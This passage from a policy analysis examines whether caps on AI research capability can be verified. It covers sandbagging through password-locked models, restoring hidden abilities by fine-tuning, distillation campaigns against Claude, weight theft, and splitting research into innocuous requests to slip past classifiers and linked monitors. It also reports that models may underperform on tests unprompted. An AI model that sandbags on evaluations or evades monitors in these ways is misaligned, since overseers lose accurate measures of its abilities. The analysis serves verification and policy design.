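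Unlearning and refusal training often hide an ability without removing it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless a password appeared in the prompt. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often restored the hidden ability without the password. In another experiment, the researchers used circuit breaking, training that disrupts a model's internal processing on chosen subjects. On a programming task, only fine-tuning restored the ability.

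Filtering the training data should be harder to undo, because the cheater would have to create an ability the model never learned rather than recover one, which presumably takes more data and computing. But AI research draws on general programming and mathematics, which developers want their models to learn for other reasons, so a filter could hardly remove everything relevant.

Once a developer has released a model openly, anyone can make these repairs. The developer of a closed model can log users' requests and withdraw access, but nobody can withdraw a downloaded file, so the verifier would have to watch everyone with a copy and some chips. Surge improved Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code with only 64 chips, and an inspector stationed at Moonshot would not have seen this work. Testers of an open model would therefore have to measure what a competent outsider could get from it with a modest amount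 of further training, by attempting that training themselves before the release.

### Deliberate underperformance

The reference developer might also cheat on the test. Suppose it trains the October model to answer as the January model would, except when a secret phrase appears in the prompt. The verifier tests it, finds January-level ability and approves it for research. The researchers' software then adds the phrase to every request, giving them a model three generations newer than the rule allows. All of this happens on declared chips, with no unusual use of power. The evidence consists of a short training run, its code, the phrase, and the employees who know about the scheme.

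Evaluators call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested whether testers could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models. Two, both versions of Meta's open 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model, did worse on some tests unless they received a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team had given some of them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the testers.

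The testers had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, vary the prompts and apply probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, flagging all three honest models as underperforming and missing one of the two that were. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two of five right, which is worse than guessing. Models that had learned to copy a real weaker model's answers were the hardest to detect. The January model is an ideal one for the reference developer to copy, since it is the model the developer wants to match.

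The probes did better than reading answers, but they also reacted to the decoys' odd habits. It is also unclear whether a probe developed on one model would work on another. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that probes' results vary from model to model and that probes carry over poorly to other kinds of deception.

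The AI Futures Project expects companies to try sandbagging if regulators tie rules to measured ability, but thinks verifiers could probably detect it. It suggests fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks during the test, and having AI auditors review all of a company's AI research for signs that models were trained to underperform.

The contest gives the first of these suggestions some support. A single correct worked example from the test was enough to restore full performance in every underperforming model. Honest models sometimes improved as well, which is why Taylor and colleagues consider the method much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. For a capability cap, removal may be enough, because the verifier has to know how capable the model is but doesn't have to establish whether anyone meant to hide it. If the rule defined tested ability as the score after fine-tuning,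 an honest model that improved would receive its higher score without anyone having to accuse its developer of sandbagging.

This works only if the testers train the model on the right tasks. Worked examples from other tests, on which the models were not underperforming, did not restore the hidden ability. AI research includes many kinds of work, and a developer could hide a model's ability in one that the testers had not thought to include. Taylor and colleagues also used tests with clear correct answers, whereas much of AI research is open-ended. They warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

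Reviewing the training records would expose a careless cheater. A better prepared one could do the short training run on chips the auditors do not know about. It could also pass the run off as compliance, because a developer that honestly wants its model to be bad at AI research would also train it to do worse on AI research tasks. The records would look much alike except for the examples in which a password restores the ability, so the cheater would need to hide only those.

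Outside testers already rely on what developers tell them. METR based its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its own test results, the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's statements about the training, the expected abilities and the elicitation. Relying on such statements is reasonable when a company has volunteered for testing, but under a binding cap the developer would have the most to gain from a low score.

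Models could also underperform on tests without anyone telling them to. They increasingly recognise tests, and Taylor and colleagues note that they can already adjust their performance to resemble weaker systems. A developer could then have a model above the cap while sincerely believing it was below.

Even without cheating, a test can prove that a model is able to do a task but not that it is unable to, because a model that fails might have succeeded with different prompts, better software or more training. Scher concludes that putting an upper bound on a model's ability is not currently feasible. A verifier could set the cap below the level it fears, but Surge's gains ranged from under 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the benchmark, so nobody can say with much confidence how large that margin should be.

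### "Easily modified", and a limit on code

Drafters have two ideas for closing the gap. One is to extend the definition of a forbidden model to models that somebody could turn into one. The other is to limit what a model learns in the first place.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, uses the wider definition. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities at or above the human level across a broad range of tasks. It would therefore cover an openly released model that needed only one more short training run to reach that level. The phrase "easily be modified" is part of the definition of superintelligence, and the bill deals with AI research separately. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’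 ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, reports that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

Adding the "easily modified" wording to a cap on AI research ability would close the legal gap, because a company could no longer defend itself by showing that its model was below the cap when tested. A verifier could prove a violation by fine-tuning a suspect model past the cap. But the wording would not help an honest company show that its model is safe to approve, since however many attempts at fine-tuning fail, a better one might succeed.

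The word "easily" is also not quantified. Surge's run would be easy for any frontier company but hard for most universities, mainly because it needed 1,700 expert-written tasks. A drafter could specify an amount of further training, for example 10^22 FLOP and a stated number of tasks, and require testers to try it before they approve a model. Inspectors could then test whether a model meets the definition, though the result would still depend on their skill. Without a specified amount, the definition could cover almost any model, because almost any model could become a more capable one with enough further training.

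Whether the bill forbids too much depends on its purpose. The sponsors wrote in their announcement that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so Reason seems right to infer that the bill would outlaw models already in use. Sanders and Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, but a ban on possession goes much further than that. It would also leave a rule like the reference developer's with hardly any permitted models, because the January model probably has the trait too. The penalties run to 20 years in prison, and Reason reports that they cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Developers cannot know what other people will add to their open models, so they would have good reason to stop releasing them.

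Scher suggests limiting training data to help prevent the development of models able to do AI research. An agreement might cap code at 5% of a model's training data and also require the finished model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research ability. Inspectors would confirm which data the developer had used and sort it into code and everything else. The methods for confirming which data was used exist only as research proposals.

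A model cannot evade the limit by underperforming in a test, because the limit does not rely on test behaviour. But if a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, a 5% limit would let it include 750 billion tokens of code. All the attempts in Surge's run, at their maximum length, would add 3.6 billion tokens, or about 0.02% of the total, so the developer could repeat that run many times and stay within the limit. A limit on the share of code would have to apply separately to fine-tuning, where a small amount of material has a large effect. Surge's earlier result with office tasks suggests that even a separate limit would leave some of the gain in place.

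The limit would also hurt people with no interest in AI research. Programming is one of the main things that customers pay for, and a model too weak at code to be useful in a laboratory would also be of little use to a bank's software department. Inspectors would have to decide whether spreadsheet formulas, machine-checkable proofs and the commands a model writes when it uses a tool count as code. The limit would apply only to models trained after the agreement, so anyone could still start from Kimi K2.7 Code, which is already available.

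## Distillation: copying ability from a stronger model

Surge AI needed 1,700 expert-written tasks to improve Kimi K2.7 Code. Someone with access to a stronger model could have that model write the tasks, solve them and mark Kimi's attempts. This is distillation, in which a weaker model (the student) learns from the output of a stronger one (the teacher). AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Under a capability cap, distillation would let a developer raise a permitted model towards the level of a forbidden one without repeating the research and training that produced the forbidden model.

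### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer collects many questions about the work the student should learn, such as repairing faulty programs. The teacher answers them, and the developer saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning behind them. The developer then discards the bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Each training step makes the student slightly more likely to write what the teacher wrote, and after enough examples the student also handles new questions more as the teacher would. In reinforcement learning, the teacher can instead score the student's own answers, as hidden tests did in Surge's run.

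A teacher model's owner can copy it more thoroughly than a customer can. Before writing each token, a model computes a probability for every possible next token. In the classical method, which *DistillGuard* (2026) traces to a 2015 paper by Hinton and colleagues, the student learns from all of these probabilities. Customers usually receive only the finished text.

Distillation needs far less computing than training a model from scratch because the student has already learned language, programming and general knowledge in pre-training. It has to learn only what the teacher does better. The developer also avoids repeating the failed experiments that went into building the teacher. If the developer is a customer of the teacher's provider, the provider's chips generate the teacher's answers.

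According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a student model can pick up general reasoning ability, which helps with nearly every task. In the company's experiments, distilled models did not keep the teacher's safeguards, and they could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges with the teacher contained little about those subjects. An inspector who searched the training data for AI research could therefore miss material that made the student better at it.

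The student usually remains weaker than its teacher. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that a White House memorandum in April conceded that copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of American models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a possible example, since US officials believe Moonshot trained it partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a test in July in which US and British government institutes gave Kimi K3 41 hacking tasks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, making the target run code of the attacker's choice, while the best proprietary models did so about 20 times on average with their safeguards off. However, customers get Fable with its hacking safeguards on, so Moonshot could hardly have copied that ability directly. The gap may be smaller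 in ordinary programming, where the teacher answers freely.

### When the teacher is legal

A capability cap may leave a stronger model in lawful use, either in another country or under an exemption. Under the capability rule, the reference developer has such a model, because the October model is allowed to serve customers but not to do research. The company could have the October model answer a few million programming questions, record the work as customer service, and train the January model on the answers.

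If the improved January model exceeded the permitted level, the company would also have to cheat on the test to use it for research. A rule based only on dates would be easier to get around, because the company could argue that it was still using the January model with some further training. Drafters could close this gap by counting a model's age from its latest training, or at least from the newest model whose output went into that training.

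A developer might distill a foreign model instead of using it directly for research partly because it wants more control. The foreign provider sees every request and can close the account, while the developer can run its own student model privately for as long as it likes.

The other lawful teacher is a model that predates the cap. Regulators could order companies to stop using such a model or to delete it, but a company that expected a cap could collect the model's answers in the months before it took effect and train a student on them later. To prevent this, the rule would also have to cover the saved answers, and a verifier can hardly confirm that a company has destroyed every copy of a text file. If the old model's developer released it openly, anyone who has downloaded it can keep producing new answers, with the full probabilities.

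### The campaigns against Claude

The best-documented cases involve companies copying a competitor's model across a border. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but on 23 February 2026 its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to extract Claude's abilities.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it was after | What pointed to it |
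| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

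The laboratories used commercial proxy services, which resell access to American models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic detected the campaigns from patterns across many requests. Its staff noticed tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow ability and spread over hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. Anthropic linked the traffic to particular companies by comparing internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases by asking other companies that had seen the same actors. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during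 that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic is the injured party and lobbies for export controls, so its account needs support from other sources. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* notes that OpenAI and Google reported similar activity the same month. OpenAI named DeepSeek in a disclosure to a House committee. These companies also have a stake in the matter, but they saw the traffic on their own systems.

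The accusations did not deter the companies. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* reports that MiniMax's shares rose 5.5% on the morning of the news, after falling more than 13% the day before. In September, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, and 23 million to Moonshot over the same months. It also attributed 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days to DeepSeek, about 80 times its February total, 3.4 million in 17 days to Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), and about 400,000 in 20 days to Xiaomi.

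The methods had changed too. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. MiniMax set up a proxy service behind a shell company. Alibaba also used Claude to help build training environments and study model designs, which is automated AI research using a competitor's model. A use restriction that binds only a company's own staff would not cover research by an outside company.

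### What governments have done

In April 2026 a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would create a public list of offenders and allow sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). In its memorandum of the same month, the White House promised to share information with companies and consider penalties. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a milder bill from October.

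The administration's statements have been harsher than its actions. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June it declined to blacklist DeepSeek to avoid friction with Beijing, although an interagency panel had approved the step. A month later, a senior White House official publicly accused Moonshot of copying Fable, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026). When the pressure continued in September, China threatened countermeasures, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

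The most detailed official accusation is a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name six companies and call distillation the core of their development strategy. Part of the evidence looks careless. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, both well after R1 came out.

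American companies disagree about which uses of distillation are acceptable. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter in July defending distillation as an essential technique, and that Meta then released a model and openly described how it had used the method. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American companies lobby instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. Nobody could enforce a capability cap's ban on copying without such a definition.

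### How little text the copying takes

In its February disclosure, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges but not the words in them. If the exchanges averaged 3,000 tokens, they would total 48 billion tokens. *GLM-5*, an article on the Z.ai model of that name, reports that the model has 40 billion parameters active for each token and was pre-trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. The copied text would equal about 0.17% of that amount.

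Training a model of GLM-5's size once on the data each company collected would take about six FLOP per active parameter per token.

| Campaign | Tokens | Share of GLM-5's pre-training text | FLOP for one pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, disclosed in February | 0.45 billion | 0.002% | 1 × 10^20 |
| Moonshot, disclosed in February | 10 billion | 0.04% | 2 × 10^21 |
| MiniMax, disclosed in February | 39 billion | 0.14% | 9 × 10^21 |
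| Alibaba, May to July | 453 billion | 1.6% | 1 × 10^23 |

GLM-5's own pre-training would total about 7 × 10^24 FLOP by the same rule. All three February campaigns fall below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty starts to require notice, and Alibaba's is roughly at the draft's limit for further training of older models.

The figure of 3,000 tokens is a guess, and coding agents often send long files with each request. At ten times as many tokens, MiniMax would be well over the notice threshold. But developers discard many answers, and Anthropic found in its own research that distillation gave large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. At about four bytes per token, all the February data would take up some 200 gigabytes as plain text. That would fit on a laptop, so inspectors would have little chance of finding a stockpile collected before a cap took effect.

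### Accounts, payments and traffic

The owner of the teacher model holds nearly all the evidence that an outsider has distilled it. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could produce. A copier can avoid both signs by spreading requests across enough accounts. Anthropic traced almost 300,000 of Moonshot's relayed requests from one ten-day period to a network of 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day, so any one of the accounts could have belonged to an ordinary customer.

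A laboratory that buys transcripts never has to contact the teacher model. The conversations were held by real users, and the provider doesn't see the vendor sell them. To detect such a purchase, a verifier would need the vendor's sales records or the laboratory's training data. MiniMax's shell company might appear in corporate registers, but its ownership was not obvious from public information.

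Providers could also look for resemblance between models. A student tends to pick up its teacher's phrasing and mistakes, and a provider can add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that may survive in the student. But the web now contains a lot of AI-written text, so a model can resemble Claude without anyone having deliberately copied it. Two laboratories may also have bought the same training material. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the Z.ai model released in August, says that American data companies are selling to Chinese laboratories. Resemblance would be a reason to ask for the training records, but without them it would be weak evidence of copying.

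Some copying is documented publicly. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents that describe the use of American models' output. People publish such documents while the practice is lawful in their country, but they would presumably stop publishing them if a treaty banned it.

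Distillation leaves almost no physical trace. The teacher's data centre does the same work for a copier as for any other customer, the answers travel over the internet, and the student's training run may be too small to require reporting. An inspector who counted chips and measured power would see nothing unusual at either end.

Detection is hardest when a company copies its own model. If the reference developer distils the October model into the January model, it needs no fraudulent accounts and makes no payments, and no competitor has a reason to complain. However, both models run on declared chips, so the verifier can get access to them. Inspectors could demand the January model's training data and run samples of it through the October model. If the text is unusually predictable to the October model, that model probably generated it. The company could paraphrase the October model's answers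 before training on them, so a negative result would not rule out distillation.

Providers have made copying harder. Anthropic, for example, now has Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full. However, *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that student models trained on commercial models' summaries still gained noticeable ability in experiments. When some companies tighten their defences, copying can move to other companies' models. After Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down, Chinese developers turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. Sharing warnings between providers would help, but Just Security notes that uncertainty about antitrust law has limited this.

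*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) finds, in an economic model, that when detection is reliable, a large enough penalty deters copying completely, whatever price the stronger company charges. But while a crude campaign from one set of accounts can be reliably detected, the use of purchased transcripts can't.

### Stealing the model itself

A thief who copies a model's weights, the file of its parameters, gets every ability of the original without any training. For a model with a trillion parameters, that file takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) distinguishes weight theft from distillation, in which someone wants most of a model's useful performance at a lower cost and does not need an exact replica. The paper's proposed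 defence against distillation does not cover weight theft or insiders.

Politicians often blur the difference between distillation and weight theft. The Model Theft Act, despite its name, concerns people who collect a model's answers, usually in breach of the terms of service. Stealing weights requires breaking into a company's systems or recruiting an employee, which is a crime under existing law. Theft may leave a trail of intrusions, unusual access to the file or a large outgoing transfer, and an employee may talk. A verifier who obtained the stolen file could also match its fingerprint with the original's. A distilled student has different parameters from its teacher, so its fingerprint would not match.

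One successful theft can undermine a capability cap more than years of distillation. The thief can immediately use the stolen model for research and train student models on its full output probabilities. A cap that exempts a few companies so they can keep stronger models would therefore need security rules for them as strict as its rules against building new models. Running a stolen model at scale takes many chips, so a verifier who missed the theft might still find the cluster.

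### Would a cap on the leaders slow the followers?

If followers depend on copying stronger models, a cap on the leading companies might slow everyone, because there would be less to copy. Supporters of a cap could then worry less about the countries and companies that do not agree to it.

Some evidence suggests that restricting distillation slows the developers who would use it. A person familiar with Z.ai's plans said that better safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5 (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). ByteDance reportedly barred its researchers from copying rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, 2026). MiniMax's rapid switch to a new Claude model suggests that the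 newest models are the most valuable to distill from.

Interconnects doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese laboratories keep up. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as its predecessor with much more reinforcement learning, and the analysis argues that nobody can simply distil the practice environments or the skill to run them at scale. It gives more weight to fast releases, good engineers and a growing Chinese market for training data. A month later, however, Anthropic reported that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had used Claude to write tasks, solutions and tests for its training, which make up much of a practice environment. Z.ai may have had both excellent engineers and considerable help. Nobody outside these companies knows how much each contributed, and Just Security, which favours sanctions, conceded in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation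 was to any one laboratory.

Even if copying matters a great deal, a cap on the leaders would slow followers only after a delay. Just Security puts the average gap between Chinese and American frontier models at about seven months. Suppose a follower at that distance owes half of its progress to copying, and the leaders stop improving but keep selling their best models. The follower keeps its full speed for about seven months, while it still has a better model to copy. Its progress then halves, but by that point it is level with the leaders and can overtake them.

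The capability rule would have an even weaker effect at first. A foreign laboratory could start copying the October model on the day it went on sale, while the reference developer's own researchers waited nine months to use it. The rule would slow the follower only later, when the leader's slower research produced weaker successors than it otherwise would have. To slow followers immediately, the leaders would have to withhold their best models from the public and give up the revenue. The AI Futures Project's August split, by contrast, reserves at least 70% of a company's computing power for outside customers, some of whom may be collecting the model's answers to train their own.

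## Splitting research into tasks that look innocuous

Making a permitted model stronger, by fine-tuning or distillation, does not help against a use restriction. But the reference developer may still use models for payroll, customer support and its commercial software, so somebody has to tell research apart from everything else people ask models to do. The argument that nobody can do this runs as follows:

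1. A verifier enforces a use restriction by judging the requests that people send to a model.
2. People can divide an AI research project into requests that look like ordinary programming, data handling or statistics.
3. A verifier who judges each request alone will therefore not detect the project.

The argument holds if the verifier can see only single requests. Whether it can see more depends on who is using the model and where it runs.

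### A filter already in use

Anthropic already enforces a narrow use restriction on its customers. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the safety documentation disclosed that the model would, without telling users, give weaker help with requests about advanced AI development. Critics objected that a tool should either do what users ask or tell them it won't (Fortune, 2026). *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company apologised within days and made the filter visible. Flagged requests now go to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time), and the user sees a notice. Anthropic gave two reasons for keeping the filter, neither related to slowing its own research: its terms forbid customers to build competing models, and it does not want foreign adversaries to improve their AI.

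According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, automated classifiers check every request to Fable. The forbidden AI work is a short list of specialised tasks, such as working on infrastructure for training across many machines, designing AI chips, and writing low-level code for certain unusual chips. The list does not include cleaning a dataset or plotting experimental results.

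The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results. If an agent opens a laboratory's training code, the classifiers check that code too, even if the instruction looked innocuous. To hide a project, a cheater would have to split up the material as well as the instructions, and a model usually does a job worse with less context.

The visible notice is fairer to honest customers, but it also lets a cheater see which requests the filter caught. Anthropic makes such probing a little more expensive by charging for refused requests about AI development, which it normally doesn't do for refused cybersecurity requests. A flagged customer still gets an answer from the weaker model, so the filter works more like a capability cap than a ban.

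### How much research companies already delegate in pieces

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides AI research into scientists' work and engineers' work. Scientists form hypotheses, choose between ideas and interpret surprising results. Engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs, make programs more efficient and collect data. Any software company needs most of the engineers' work, and AI systems have helped most with that work. One employee of a frontier company told the workshop that he was using AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. Many such environments are small programs, so a request for one could easily look like a request for an ordinary application.

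*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code was the largest category in January and grew further by August, while technical help and the monitoring of runs also rose noticeably. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction. Researchers therefore still do most of the planning themselves, and the plan is the most distinctive part of a research project.

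In November OpenAI followed up with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes reports the main figures in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone.

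Success depended heavily on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents working unaided succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running models and serving them to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, also reports OpenAI's view that humans are still central to AI development. Low-level performance code is close to what Anthropic's filter looks for. If this pattern is general, agents help least with some of the work that is easiest to recognise, and a cheater would lose little by leaving that work to human engineers.

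Splitting research into small tasks makes automation less useful. A person, or a program the filter doesn't cover, has to separate each piece from the project, check the result and fit it back in. Researchers are giving agents longer and higher-level assignments because those save the most time. An evader who can send only small pieces loses much of that saving, and the loss will probably grow as agents improve. But the pieces would still be valuable. In response to a hypothetical survey question for the November report, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep frontier coding agents.

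### A project of 200 tasks

Suppose a laboratory divides a research project into 200 tasks and sends each to a model as a separate request. A specialist would recognise 10 of them as AI research, and a monitor independently flags each of those 10 with a probability of 20%. The chance that the monitor misses all 10 is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that it flags at least one is about 89%.

The provider also handles 100 million ordinary requests a day, and the monitor wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of them. On average, the monitor correctly flags two of the project's requests, among 100,000 false flags. Checking them all at five minutes each would take more than a thousand people a full working day. False alarms also outnumber correct flags when a verifier screens research teams, because violations are rare there too.

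Even a filter with a tenth as many false alarms would produce 10,000 of them alongside the two correct flags. An AI reviewer could read every flagged request in minutes, but would often have no grounds for a decision, because a request to speed up a data loader looks the same whether it comes from a hospital or a secret research programme. A filter that judges one request at a time cannot detect a purpose that is apparent only from several requests together.

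A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 is a plausible assumption. Anthropic's original documentation, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that the safeguards for AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 30,000 requests out of 100 million. Anthropic can keep the number that low because its list of forbidden tasks is short. Expanding the list to cover data handling and statistics would catch more research, but also far more unrelated requests. Fable's biology filter, which is stricter, downgraded even the question "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

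### Linking requests to one project

Now suppose the monitor stays the same, but the verifier knows which customer sent each request. The 100 million requests come from 500,000 customers who send 200 a day each, and the laboratory is one more customer of the same size. An ordinary customer gets one false flag every five days on average, while the laboratory gets a little over two flags a day.

After a single day, the laboratory is still hard to tell apart from innocent customers. If the verifier investigated everyone with three or more flags, it would catch the laboratory 38% of the time and also investigate about 570 innocent customers. But a laboratory that relies on AI would presumably run one such project after another. If it sends 200 similar tasks every day for a week, and the verifier investigates everyone with ten or more flags, the chance of catching it rises to about 96%, and on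 average only one innocent customer is investigated. Linking tasks makes this possible even with a filter that misses four out of five recognisable tasks.

The calculation relies on two assumptions that a real verifier could not take for granted. One is that false alarms fall on customers at random. In practice they would fall repeatedly on companies whose honest work resembles AI research, such as a firm that trains small models to read medical scans. Anthropic expected its affected traffic to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, which in this example would be fewer than 500 customers. Linkage would produce a shortlist, and the verifier would still have to ask each customer on it what the work was for.

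The other assumption is that the laboratory sends all its requests from one account. If it spread them over a hundred accounts, each would collect about one flag every six or seven weeks, fewer than an ordinary customer. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges this limit of monitoring by account and suggests that providers make throwaway identities harder to obtain, for instance with stronger identity or payment checks.

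Providers can also link requests by content. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this to detect hacking. An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspicion, and the system then groups it with similar earlier requests from all users. When a group's combined suspicion is high enough, a language model reads its most suspicious requests together. Most requests never reach that last step, so about 99% of traffic is barely delayed.

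Brown and colleagues hid hacking campaigns, each spread over many accounts, among ordinary conversations. When ordinary conversations outnumbered the harmful ones 100 to 1, the linked monitor caught 66% of campaigns and wrongly refused 1.5% of ordinary conversations. The best unlinked monitor caught 55% at the same rate of wrongful refusals. To catch 85% of campaigns, the linked monitor had to refuse 4.3% of ordinary conversations, and the unlinked one had to refuse 9%. The linked monitor also caught campaigns at an earlier stage.

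These gains are modest, and they shrink as ordinary traffic grows. In the 200-task example, ordinary requests outnumber the project's by half a million to one, and a false-alarm rate of 1.5% would mean about 1.5 million false alarms a day. Requests for AI research are probably also harder to group than requests for hacking. The steps of a break-in share a target and a goal that few honest users have, whereas the steps of a research project resemble the daily work of every company that trains its own models. Similar content could help a verifier link accounts that already look suspicious for other reasons, such as a shared payment method, but it is unlikely to be enough alone.

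Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor then spent two months trying to get past it. They tended to reuse variations of the same approach across accounts, so linkage also caught attempts it was not designed to catch. Brown and colleagues concede that someone who works very hard to disguise a campaign can still hide part of it.

### The cost in privacy

To link requests, a provider has to record who asked what and search the records for patterns. In the example, it would have to do this for 500,000 customers to find one laboratory. The records would include companies' unreleased products, lawyers' drafts and people's medical questions. A laboratory could also divide its requests among several providers, so a thorough verifier would want to combine their records, and a government might end up with access to all of them. Scher warns that bad actors could misuse verification tools for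 political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that a careless design could leak secrets.

To limit the intrusion, a rule could require linkage only for organisations that spend more than, say, $500 a day on agent work, and leave everybody else's records alone. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. Hardly any private person spends a hundredth of the median. A laboratory could evade the rule by spreading its work over many small accounts. To prevent that, providers would have to check the identity of small customers too, which brings back part of the intrusion. The verifier could still keep identity records separate from records of use, with the provider confirming that different people hold the small accounts without storing or comparing what they ask.

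Automated review can limit what human reviewers see. The linking system could run on the provider's own computers and pass on only the shortlist of customers, with a reason for each name. Those customers would need a way to answer the accusation, since many of them would be innocent.

### Private chips, customers and staff

All of this depends on a provider that keeps records. Someone who runs an openly released model on private chips has no provider, so nobody else sees the requests. Scher thinks AI companies could easily add AI research to the uses their filters already prohibit, but would find it much harder to prove to inspectors that the filters cover everything. Inference needs so few chips that the verifier would have to monitor virtually every relevant cluster.

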